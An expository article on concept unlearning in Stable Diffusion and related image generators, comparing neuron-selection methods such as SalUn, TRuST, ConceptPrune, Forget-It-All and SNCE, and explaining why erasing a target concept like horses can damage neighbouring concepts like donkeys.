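# Why Unlearning Methods Based on Fixed Concept Neurons Can Damage Related Concepts

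## Unlearning a concept by editing a few neurons

Concept unlearning means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing one kind of content, such as an object, an artist's style or nudity, but still produces everything else. It tends to damage some of the content it should preserve. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, removed horses from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model from 2022, and then prompted the edited model for other things. One method they used, SalUn, changes only a preselected set of weights. After this edit, 95 percent of the images from prompts naming a horse were no longer recognisable as horses. But a classifier recognised donkeys, ponies, zebras and four other horse-like animals only 39 percent as often as before, on average, compared with 92 percent for unrelated things such as cacti.

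Horse is the target concept, which the model should stop producing. Donkey is a neighbouring concept, which resembles the target in meaning or in how the model represents it, and should survive the edit. Cactus is an unrelated control concept, used to check whether the edit harmed the model in general. Damage to anything other than the target is called spillover. In the horse experiment, most of the spillover fell on neighbouring concepts, which suggests that the model had not simply become worse at drawing.

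### How the model turns a prompt into a picture

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and expands them again, shrinks each training picture to a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent. The training procedure mixes random noise into the latent, and a second network, the U-Net, learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the picture's caption. Its loss is the average squared error

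$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

in which $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ the latent at noise level $t$, $c$ the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a U-Net with weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, takes away some of what the U-Net predicts to be noise, and repeats (50 times in the experiments of Wang and colleagues). The autoencoder then expands the clean latent into an image.

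At every step, the U-Net makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The difference between them is roughly the prompt's contribution, and the sampler amplifies it so that the image follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance, and one of the best-known unlearning methods applies it in reverse.

The words themselves enter through layers called cross-attention. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Put the image features at one layer into a matrix $X$, with one row for each location in the picture, and the word vectors into a matrix $Y$, with one row for each token. Three matrices of weights then produce queries, keys and values:

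$$Q = XW_q, \quad K = YW_k, \quad V = YW_v, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The layer compares the query of each location with the key of each word. The softmax converts these matches into shares that add up to one, and the location receives a mixture of the words' values in those shares. With the prompt "a horse in a field", a patch where a flank is forming might draw most of its mixture from "horse" and a patch beneath it from "field". One can plot the shares as a map for each word, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) does for "bear" and "bird". Because the text reaches the picture through these three matrices, much of the work on unlearning edits them and leaves the rest alone. Not every generator has them in this form. FLUX, a newer model, processes text and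 image in joint attention layers, and most of the evidence comes from the older Stable Diffusion design.

A weight is a stored number, such as one entry of $W_k$. It is the same for every prompt and changes only when somebody trains or edits the model. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has about 860 million weights, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). An activation is a number that the network computes while generating a picture, so it changes with the prompt and the denoising step. A neuron usually means a unit that combines its inputs according to its weights and outputs an activation.

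The literature on unlearning uses "neuron" more loosely, so a finding about one kind of concept neuron may not hold for another. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept neuron as a single weight in the query, key or value matrices whose slight adjustment measurably changes how well the picture matches the concept. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) looks for concept neurons in the outputs of the U-Net's convolutional blocks, so its neurons are units in the ordinary sense.

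Activations can also be used to decide which concepts count as neighbours. Wang and colleagues listed ten plausible neighbours of horse, averaged each one's cross-attention activations over 50 prompts, and kept those whose average was close to that of horse. They kept pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule, and excluded camel, bison and mustang, which is also the name of a car.

### Why people edit instead of retraining

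Image generators learn from enormous collections of web pictures, and some of what they learn is unwelcome. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 risky prompts from a benchmark through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images. They also worried about copyright, since a prompt as short as "art in the style of" a living artist can produce a passable imitation, and several artists had already sued. Machine unlearning first grew out of privacy rules such as the right to be forgotten, under which a person may demand that a company delete their data. In those cases the records to forget are known, whereas a model may have learned "horse" or "nudity" from a large part of its training set that nobody has identified.

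The cleanest way to unlearn a concept is to delete its images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls retraining the gold standard. In its test, a small model retrained without airplane images produced an unrelated image for the label "airplane", and its other classes looked as good as before. But retraining a large model takes far more computation. Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the detector still flagged 417 images on the same risky prompts. Users also complained that picture quality had dropped. By comparison, Mansi and colleagues report that SalUn takes two hours on a single GPU, and the faster version of their own method, TRuST, takes fifteen minutes.

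A filter that blocks bad outputs takes even less work, but anyone who has the weights and code of an open model can switch it off. An edit to the weights is included in every copy of the model. The usual compromise is therefore fine-tuning, which means briefly training the finished model further on a new objective.

Researchers mostly use four general measures to judge whether an edit removed the target and preserved the rest of the model's output. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from prompts naming the target in which a classifier no longer finds it. UA measures only removal, so an image of grey static counts as a success. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far a set of generated images departs from a reference set by comparing statistics of the features that a recognition network extracts from each. Lower is better, and papers often give the change from the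 unedited model instead of the raw value. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, based on how close together the CLIP network places them in a shared space. TIFA measures the same match by turning the prompt into questions about the image (is there a boy, is he holding a gun?) and reporting the share that a question-answering model gets right.

To check whether unlearning has preserved other concepts, researchers usually compute FID, CLIP score and TIFA on a broad set of everyday captions. These scores can hide damage to individual concepts. If one caption in a thousand mentions a donkey, all three scores would barely change even if the model could no longer generate donkeys at all.

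### Many weights or a few

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, called ESD, fine-tunes whole families of layers. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains the edited model so that its prediction for the target prompt $c$ matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution, which guidance amplifies. The minus sign reverses it, so a prompt that includes a horse steers the edited model away from horses, with a strength set by $\eta$.

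The effect of editing on other concepts depends heavily on which layers are edited. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style by editing only the cross-attention layers, the style disappeared for prompts that named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. Editing the remaining layers instead also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other styles. For nudity, they preferred this broader effect because a prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning nudity. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) likewise found that edits outside cross-attention removed nudity significantly better.

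If the choice between two families of layers makes that much difference, a finer choice ought to do better still, and this is the idea behind selecting individual weights. Fan and colleagues start from evidence that large networks are modular to some extent, meaning that they divide into parts one can update separately. SalUn scores the weights once, on the unedited model, by how strongly each affects a loss on pictures of the target, and by default marks the upper half. The marks form a mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros, and the edited weights are

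$$\theta_u = m \odot (\theta_o + \Delta\theta) + (1 - m) \odot \theta_o$$

Here $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change made by fine-tuning, and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Fine-tuning can change only the weights where the mask is one, and the rest keep their original values. SalUn uses a fixed mask, meaning that it never revises which weights can change.

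Small edits are appealing because the less an edit changes, the less it can break, and there is some evidence for this. Fan and colleagues removed ten object classes from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. SalUn reached an average UA of 99.8 percent with an FID of 1.22 on the classes it was supposed to keep, compared with 99.4 percent and 1.49 for ESD. When they gave the small airplane model a random mask, some images turned into noise and other classes got worse, which suggests that the choice of weights matters as well as their number. But the ten classes include a golf ball, a church, a chain saw and a French horn, and no two of the ten are as closely related as a donkey and a horse, so this test could hardly have detected damage to close neighbours.

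### Four claims in one assumption

Picking the neurons once and editing only those makes sense if four assumptions about the model hold. Each can be false while the others are true, although they sound alike and papers seldom separate them.

One assumption is concentration, meaning that a small number of units carries the target concept. If the concept "horse" depends a little on nearly every unit, the mask has to be large and the advantage over editing the whole network shrinks. Methods rely on this assumption to very different degrees. SalUn relies on it little, since it edits half the weights by default, whereas Mansi and colleagues at one point work with just 14 concept neurons for "dog".

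Another claim, exclusivity, is that these units serve no other concept. If some of the units behind horses also shape the ears and legs of donkeys, suppressing them will damage the model's depiction of donkeys, even if the edit changes nothing outside the mask. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes this as the basic weakness of any method that works with neurons, because a single neuron may encode several concepts.

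Completeness is the claim that the chosen units carry all of the target concept. If it is false, the edited model may no longer produce horses when the prompt says "horse", but can still produce them for a prompt such as "a jockey at the racetrack", an example from Wang and colleagues. This leak doesn't itself damage the model's ability to produce donkeys. The damage comes if the engineer responds by making the edit stronger or broader.

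Finally, the stability assumption is that the units that matter at the start will keep mattering as the model changes. There is no obvious reason why they should, since a weight's influence depends on the values of many other weights, which fine-tuning is also changing. If importance shifts during training, a fixed mask keeps updating weights that are less and less relevant to horses and keeps freezing the ones that have become important. Mansi and colleagues identify this assumption in SalUn, which they describe as relying on "static" neurons, and their own method recomputes the mask after every update.

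The remedy depends on which claim fails. Recomputing the mask addresses a failure of stability, and it may also add units that the first selection missed, but it does not address a failure of exclusivity. If the same ten neurons carried all of "horse" throughout the edit and were also used to generate donkeys, a recomputed mask would select those ten neurons every time, and the edit would damage the model's ability to generate donkeys no less than it would with a fixed mask.

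Poor results on donkeys after a horse edit are therefore weak evidence against fixed masks in particular. SalUn's 39 percent could come from shared neurons, an outdated mask, or both. The training objective could also contribute, since SalUn trains the model to treat the target prompt as if it named something else, and this might affect donkeys regardless of the mask. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary one and hold the others constant.

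## How the concept neurons are chosen

An edit limited to concept neurons can only be as selective as the procedure that picks them. Published procedures score different units, use different signals and set very different cut-offs, so they may pick sets of neurons that barely overlap.

The term "concept neurons" comes from *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced them in diffusion models for customised generation. The goal there is nearly the opposite of unlearning, since a user teaches a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few photographs and then places it in new scenes. Mansi and colleagues credit *Cones* and two other studies with showing that certain groups of neurons and layers in cross-attention contribute most to a concept. This finding suggests that a concept such as dogs could be removed by changing the weights that contribute most to it. Removal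 is safe only if those weights are exclusive to dogs, whereas customisation succeeds as long as the new dog appears, even if the weights also serve other animals.

### Scoring weights by their gradients

SalUn's score for a weight is a gradient: the rate at which the model's error in predicting noise, on pictures of the target, would change if somebody nudged the weight slightly. SalUn ignores the sign and compares the size with a threshold $\gamma$:

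$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta_o} \geq \gamma, \qquad m_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The default threshold is the median, so the mask covers half the weights. Fan and colleagues' comparison with a random mask is the main evidence that this score is useful.

The weak point is the signal. A picture of a horse usually contains grass and sky as well, and the noise error depends on all of it, so a weight that matters only for grass can still get a high score. Mansi and colleagues make a similar objection: the noise error has no direct connection to the concept. Their method, TRuST, uses the CLIP score instead. It generates an image from the target prompt, computes how well the image matches the prompt, and works backwards through the generator to find the gradient $G_i$ of that match for each weight in the query, key and value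 matrices of cross-attention. It marks a weight when

$$G_i > \mu_G + \xi\,\sigma_G$$

where $G_i$ is again an absolute value, $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values, and $\xi$ is a number the user sets. A median always marks half the weights, but this rule lets the size of the set depend on how unevenly the gradients are spread.

Mansi and colleagues tried three values of $\xi$ and judged the results by the average of UA and retaining accuracy, the share of images of other concepts that a classifier still recognises.

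| ξ | Neurons marked | Fine-tuning steps | Average of UA and retaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 70 | 93.37% |
| 2 | 15 | 110 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 300 | 100% |

The value 2 was chosen as a compromise between speed and accuracy. A smaller set of neurons made the edit slower, perhaps because each step could change only a few weights. A larger set was faster but less accurate, although the accuracy score averages removal and retention, so it is unclear which of the two got worse. The test also can't show whether editing 7 neurons preserves other concepts better than editing 15, because both got a perfect score. TRuST picks its neurons again at each step, so 7 is the size of one mask, and the edit may have changed many more weights over 300 steps.

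The counts are puzzlingly low. Mansi and colleagues define a concept neuron as a single weight, and the query, key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 hold about 32 million of them. With any ordinary spread of gradients, a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean would mark hundreds of thousands of weights. It would mark only 15 if a handful of extreme values accounted for nearly all the influence.

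One possible explanation is that the count refers to attention heads. Each cross-attention layer has eight parallel heads, each with separate blocks of query, key and value weights, and Mansi and colleagues plot some of their gradients as averages per head. The model has 384 such blocks, so 15 would be about 4 percent of them, roughly what this cut-off should give. Fifteen blocks of average size contain more than a million weights, so editing them would be far less precise than editing 15 weights.

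### Scoring weights by the signal they carry

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a weight, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing the weight. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) uses a score designed for removal and applies it to weights outside cross-attention. In the U-Net, each cross-attention layer is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each location in the image separately. The network's first set of weights turns the location's features into a longer list of activations $h$, and its second set, $W$, combines these into the output. ConceptPrune scores the individual weights in $W$ in all 16 feed-forward networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chavhan and colleagues chose $W$ after also trying the first set and the cross-attention matrices, which worked less well.

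The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects activation $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert h_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of that activation across prompts and locations. A weight scores high if both it and its input are large. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, which a model can usually do without, while ConceptPrune deletes the ones with the highest scores.

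To avoid deleting weights needed for every picture, it computes the scores twice from the same starting noise, once for target prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and once for reference prompts such as "a cat". A weight counts as a "skilled neuron" at a given denoising step if it is in the top $k$ percent of its row for the target prompts and scores higher for them than for the reference prompts. Chavhan and colleagues tuned $k$ between 0.5 and 5 for each concept to best balance removing the target with keeping everything else. They then pooled the skilled neurons from the early denoising steps, usually the first ten of 50, and set them to zero.

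Pruning methods such as ConceptPrune fix their choice of neurons but do no fine-tuning afterwards, so the model doesn't change in ways that make the mask outdated. If a ConceptPrune edit makes the model worse at generating donkeys, an outdated mask cannot be the reason. Pruning methods therefore help separate the effects of shared neurons from those of an outdated mask.

ConceptPrune's results on preservation are among the best evidence for localisation. Chavhan and colleagues used it to remove the ten classes of Imagenette, the set of unrelated objects that Fan and colleagues also used, one at a time. A classifier then recognised the erased object in 1.7 percent of its images and the other nine in 85.9 percent of theirs. The figures were 12.5 and 66.9 percent for ESD, and 2.7 and 80.2 percent for UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them. ConceptPrune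 did better than both methods on both measures while deleting no more than about 0.12 percent of the model's weights. When the targets were five painters' styles, FID on everyday captions worsened modestly, from 14.5 to 16.9, and Chavhan and colleagues report little harm to similar painters' styles.

Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, develop this approach for removing several concepts at once. They add a third factor to the score:

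$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 \cdot |\cos(X_j, Y_i)|$$

$X_j$ is the input that the weight receives and $Y_i$ is the output to which it contributes. The cosine is close to zero when the output does not follow the input, so a weight with a strong signal still scores low if that signal has little to do with the result. Deng and colleagues compute $U$ for concept prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and for base prompts such as "a table", and combine the two into what they call contrastive concept saliency:

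$$S = \max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the average scores for the two kinds of prompt and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation for the base prompts. To score above zero, a weight must respond to the golf ball by more than its normal variation across pictures of tables. The procedure needs few pictures: results barely changed between five samples per concept and twenty.

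A weight might respond strongly but only briefly, so the method also measures how long the response lasts. Half of a weight's final score is its average saliency over the denoising steps, and the other half is the share of steps in which it ranks near the top of its layer. To enter the mask, a weight must be in the top 0.7 to 3 percent, depending on the concept, both among the weights that feed the same output and in the layer as a whole. The selection takes about 11 seconds per concept. The method then sets the chosen weights to zero, again without training.

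Before deleting any weights, Deng and colleagues check how many of the targets each one serves. In their experiments on the ten Imagenette classes, they marked 207,571 weights, of which 1,348 appeared in the masks of at least six classes. They call such weights concept-agnostic and keep them, reasoning that they help to form images in general. When they deleted these weights too, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.42 in the unedited model to 28.32. Keeping them, though they made up less than 1 percent of the marked weights, raised the score to 29.46 and so recovered more than a third of the loss. The erased objects became only slightly more recognisable, at 1.9 percent instead of 1.6.

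In the same count, about a fifth of the marked weights (42,562) appeared in the masks of two or more classes, even though the classes are as different as a church and a tench. Closely related classes, such as horses and donkeys, would presumably share more.

Deng and colleagues also removed five Imagenette classes together and measured what happened to the other five.

| Method | Erased classes still recognised | Kept classes recognised |
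|---|---|---|
| Forget-It-All | 2.1% | 76.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| UCE | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| SalUn | 22.3% | 77.4% |
| ESD | 26.6% | 72.2% |

Forget-It-All has the best combination by a clear margin. ConceptPrune, which pools the masks of all five targets, does much worse here than in its original tests on single objects. But the unedited model scores about 94 percent on the five kept classes, so even the best method lost about 18 points on objects that have little in common with the targets. Removing nudity did less damage. The number of exposed body parts found by a detector fell from 743 to 32, while FID and CLIP score on everyday captions stayed almost the same.

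### A neuron outside the image model

In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) make the most extreme claim of concentration, reporting that suppressing one neuron is enough to remove most nudity. The "neuron" in their method, SNCE, is a feature learned by a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, rather than a unit of Stable Diffusion itself. SNCE trains this autoencoder on activations from the ninth block of the text encoder. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector using only 32 of its 3,072 features, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable idea.

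To find the right one, He and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts for each concept, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They discarded every feature that was active for the second kind of prompt and ranked the rest by

$$s_i = f_i \times \bar{Z}_i$$

where $f_i$ counts how often feature $i$ is active across the words of the concept prompts and $\bar{Z}_i$ is its average strength. They kept the top 1, 10 or 20 features. When a user enters a prompt, SNCE subtracts the chosen features from the encoded text before it reaches the U-Net. The selection is fixed, but the method never changes the model's weights, so they can't drift during the edit. On the other hand, anyone with a copy of an open model can leave the subtraction out, just as they can switch off a filter.

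With a single feature, the number of exposed body parts detected on a benchmark of risky prompts fell from 646 to 25. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.34 to 30.97, and SNCE had the best FID among the methods for which He and colleagues report one. With 20 features, detections fell to 17, but the CLIP score and FID both got slightly worse.

These results are strong, but they support a narrower claim than the title suggests. They show that much of what the text encoder passes on about nudity lies along one direction, not that the image model keeps nudity in one place. The autoencoder was also trained on 30,000 prompts chosen largely because they were unsafe, including those in the benchmark used for the test, so a feature devoted to nudity is not very surprising. The results give little evidence about whether horses and donkeys would get separate features.

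The 646 detections used to measure success include feet, bellies and armpits, and detections of feet fell from 42 to 2. If some of those feet belonged to people who were merely barefoot, the test counted damage to a related concept as successful removal.

### What the target is compared with

ConceptPrune, Forget-It-All and SNCE all look for units that respond more to the target than to something else, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal. For objects, ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All use the same scene without the object. To remove horses, they would compare "a horse in a park" with "a park". This excludes weights used to draw parks. But a weight used to draw hooves and manes, for both horses and donkeys, also responds more strongly to a horse in a park than to an empty park, so it isn't excluded. For painters, the comparison separates Van Gogh from an ordinary picture of a cat,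 but not necessarily from Monet. SNCE's pairs mostly just delete the concept from the prompt, so they have the same problem. SalUn and TRuST score the target without any comparison.

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) seems to have had this problem. The first version of the paper noted that removing the English Springer, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related breeds. The method selected weights by comparing a springer in a scene with the scene alone, so it would also have selected weights used for dogs in general. The damage could not show up in the Imagenette scores, because the springer is the only dog among the ten classes.

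One could add pictures of donkeys to the comparison and reject any weight that responds to both horses and donkeys. Forget-It-All's rule for concept-agnostic weights is the closest to this among these methods, but it compares the target only with other concepts that the user also wants to remove. If horses and donkeys share most of their weights, however, rejecting the shared ones might leave too few to remove the horse concept.

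### Sets that differ by a factor of millions

The sizes of the chosen sets are hard to reconcile with a common idea of what a concept neuron is. The table's figure for SalUn assumes that SalUn's default mask covers the whole U-Net, which Chavhan and colleagues list as the part SalUn trains.

| Method | Unit scored | Typical size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | single weight | half of all weights, about 430 million |
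| ConceptPrune | single weight in a feed-forward layer | about 1 million |
| Forget-It-All | single weight in a feed-forward layer | about 208,000 for ten concepts together |
| TRuST | single cross-attention weight, by its authors' definition | 7 to 34 |
| SNCE | learned feature of the text encoder | 1 to 20 |

The small size of these sets is weak evidence that a concept is concentrated in a few weights. A rule that takes the top 2 percent of each row will select about 2 percent of the weights whether the concept depends on a few of them or is spread across all of them, so the size of ConceptPrune's mask mostly reflects its settings. Better evidence is that deleting the selected weights removes the target but leaves most other objects intact.

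The methods also search different layers. TRuST searches only cross-attention. When Deng and colleagues deleted the weights their procedure chose in the second feed-forward layer, the erased objects remained recognisable in 1.9 percent of images. The figure was 38.9 percent for cross-attention key weights and 73.4 percent for cross-attention value weights. Cross-attention could still be the right place for fine-tuning, which can change a weight in any direction instead of just setting it to zero. But these differences mean that a set of concept neurons depends on the model, the score and the type of edit, and doesn't by itself show where the model stores a concept such as horses.

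SalUn and TRuST differ in whether they refresh the mask, but also in how many weights they select, which layers they search, what signal they score and how they train. Any of these differences could explain a gap in their results. When Mansi and colleagues removed nudity, SalUn raised FID by 27.31, the largest increase of any method they tested, while TRuST raised it by as little as 0.016. In Deng and colleagues' test with five objects, however, SalUn preserved other classes about as well as any method. The two tests had different targets and settings, so their results need not conflict, but neither shows what a fixed mask does in general.

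### Localisation in newer models

Pruning single weights has worked on newer versions of Stable Diffusion. Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to remove painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from SDXL, a larger model from 2023, and found that it removed them more thoroughly than UCE. Deng and colleagues removed the ten Imagenette classes from SDXL, and recognition of those classes fell from 91.5 to 3.2 percent. FID on everyday captions rose from 13.4 to 17.8, a smaller rise than with UCE but not a trivial one. Both models still use a U-Net with cross-attention, so these tests cover a larger model of the same kind.

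The evidence for other designs is coarser. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite work that traces visual knowledge in diffusion transformers, the family that includes FLUX, to particular blocks. A block is a whole stage of the network, with far more weights than any of the pruning masks select. Jiang and colleagues themselves study visual autoregressive models, which predict a low-resolution picture and then add detail at successively finer scales. They found that locating concepts by layer alone, as in diffusion models, was imprecise in visual autoregressive models.

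Their method, LoCo, scores combinations of a layer, a scale and a position in the picture. The score measures how much information each position draws from the words that name the concept, averaged over many prompts:

$$\text{Score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\lVert \left[\, \sum_{j \in c} a^{1}_{pj} v^{1}_{j}\,;\ \ldots\,;\ \sum_{j \in c} a^{H}_{pj} v^{H}_{j} \,\right] \right\rVert_2$$

For layer $\ell$, scale $s$ and position $p$, $a^{h}_{pj}$ is the share of attention that the position gives to word $j$ in head $h$, and $v^{h}_{j}$ is that word's value vector. The sums run over the words that name the concept $c$. LoCo ranks all combinations of layer, scale and position once, keeps the top 5 percent by default, and restricts fine-tuning to them. These combinations are not neurons in the earlier sense, because the same weights process every position at a given layer.

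Jiang and colleagues varied the cut-off while removing nudity from Infinity-8B, a model of this type. The original model produced 211 detections on the risky prompts.

| Combinations edited | Nudity detections | FID on everyday captions | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| top 1% | 118 | 29.42 | 31.38 |
| top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| top 10% | 59 | 32.14 | 29.88 |
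| all | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |

At a cut-off of 5 percent, the localised edit beat fine-tuning the full model on all three measures, though the differences in image quality were small. At 1 percent it hardly affected other pictures but left more than half of the nudity detections, and at 10 percent it removed more nudity but visibly degraded other pictures. The comparison measures preservation only by FID and CLIP score on everyday captions, so it does not show how the cut-off affects closely related concepts.

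## Testing whether the chosen neurons serve only one concept

The scores used to choose concept neurons measure how much each neuron matters for the target concept. A neuron with a high score for horses may matter just as much for donkeys, and the model may be able to draw a horse without it. To check for these problems, researchers can switch the chosen neurons off, usually by setting them to zero, and see what the model can no longer draw. They can also repeat the selection for several concepts and count the neurons that appear in more than one set.

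As with pruning, neither test involves fine-tuning, so an outdated mask cannot explain the results.

### What each test can miss

Suppose a toy model has four neurons and draws three concepts. Each number in the table is invented and shows how many points a neuron contributes to one concept. A viewer can recognise a concept if the working neurons contribute at least 5 of its 10 points.

| Neuron | Horse | Donkey | Cactus |
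|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 9 |

A rule that selects every neuron contributing 3 or more points would select A and B for horse, A for donkey and D for cactus. A is the most important neuron for horses, but switching off A alone leaves horses with 6 points, which is enough to recognise them, and donkeys with 4, which is not. The edit would therefore remove donkeys instead of horses. B is exclusive to horses, but the model can draw a horse without it. Switching off both A and B removes horses and donkeys and leaves cacti unaffected.

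Comparing the sets would give some warning of this, because A appears in the sets for both horse and donkey. But the two animals also share C and D, which fall below the cut-off, so the comparison understates their overlap. It also doesn't show how much harm removing a shared neuron would do.

Switching neurons off measures the harm directly. But later layers learned to work with those neurons' normal outputs, so setting the outputs to zero may disturb the picture for reasons unrelated to any concept. A good test therefore also switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, to measure how much harm comes from switching off neurons in general.

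### Switching off Van Gogh and dogs

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mansi and colleagues switched off the 23 neurons that TRuST's score picked out for "Van Gogh", and the painter's style disappeared. But pictures that had nothing to do with Van Gogh also got worse, including one of a realistic man. Mansi and colleagues suggest that the neurons also held information about these other concepts, a phenomenon they call neuron multiplexing.

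By contrast, the model still drew dogs with all 14 "Dog" neurons switched off. Mansi and colleagues conclude that these neurons were responsible for only some of the information about dogs, and that the rest is spread across the entire network.

Both results rest on a handful of example images. Without rates, one can't tell how often Van Gogh's style survived or how many other subjects were damaged. There is also no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which matters most for Van Gogh because his style depends on brushwork and colour. General damage to the image could remove both even if the 23 neurons had no special connection with his style. The damage to the realistic man makes this explanation more plausible.

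It is also unclear whether the neurons Mansi and colleagues switched off are single weights or whole blocks of attention weights. They describe the test as setting activations to zero, which doesn't fit single weights because a single weight has no activation. If the neurons are blocks, 23 of them would be about 6 percent of the total, so some harm to unrelated pictures would be unsurprising. It would be remarkable, though, if switching off only 23 single weights could remove a style.

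The dog result is easier to interpret. The model can draw a dog without the 14 neurons, so the set is incomplete. But this doesn't show that the concept is spread across the entire network. TRuST searches only cross-attention, where deletion worked much less well for Deng and colleagues than in the feed-forward layers. The 14 neurons may have been too few, or in the wrong layers.

Mansi and colleagues use this result to argue for choosing the neurons again at every step of fine-tuning, but it only partly supports their argument. The first selection missed some of what the model uses to draw dogs, though a larger fixed mask might have caught that too. Because the test involved no fine-tuning, it can't show whether the important neurons change during fine-tuning.

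### Counting shared neurons

Mansi and colleagues also compared the neurons found for related prompts. "Cat" and "Cat on a Table" shared 7 neurons and had 17 and 20 "for themselves". It is unclear from this wording whether the 17 and 20 include the shared 7.

A common measure of overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

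The overlap is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. If 17 and 20 are the full sizes of the two sets, they share 7 of 30 distinct neurons, or 23 percent. If those counts exclude the shared neurons, they share 7 of 44, or 16 percent. Both figures are well above chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 384 attention blocks, would share one or two members on average, and two sets drawn from millions of single weights would almost never share any.

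"Cat on a Table" is a poor test of whether related concepts share neurons, because it is the same concept with a table added. If a fixed group of neurons represented "cat", nearly all of them should also be selected for "Cat on a Table", but fewer than half were. One possible reason is that TRuST selects neurons whose gradients stand out from the rest. If the table produces strong gradients of its own, some of the cat's neurons may fall below the cut-off. The selected set would then depend on the whole prompt as well as the concept.

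A more useful comparison would include a cat and a dog, to measure how much related concepts share, and a cat and a mountain, to measure how much any two prompts share. The closest available evidence is a count by Deng and colleagues, who found that about a fifth of the weights marked for ten unrelated objects belonged to more than one object. With ten random masks of the same size, well under 1 percent of the marked weights would be in more than one mask. So even unrelated objects, such as a church and a golf ball, seem to share far more weights than chance would predict, perhaps because some weights are large and active in almost every picture.

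### One neuron for several concepts, several neurons for one

A polysemantic neuron serves several concepts, while a distributed concept depends on many neurons. The two often occur together but cause different failures. Suppressing a polysemantic neuron harms every concept it serves, including the target, so exclusivity fails. Suppressing a few of the neurons behind a distributed concept leaves the target recognisable, so completeness fails. The Van Gogh test looks like the first failure and the dog test like the second. If the target is distributed across polysemantic neurons, a small mask will not remove it and a large one will damage many other concepts.

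People usually call a neuron "polysemantic" when it responds to unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2020 study of a small language model in which the neurons examined seemed to respond to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

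The leading explanation for these mixtures is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. This does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

By contrast, a neuron that helps to draw hooves serves both horses and donkeys because both have hooves. This difference affects which concepts unlearning is likely to damage. If neurons mixed concepts at random, removing horses would be about as likely to damage cacti as donkeys. If neurons instead represent parts and properties that similar things share, removing horses should mostly damage donkeys and zebras.

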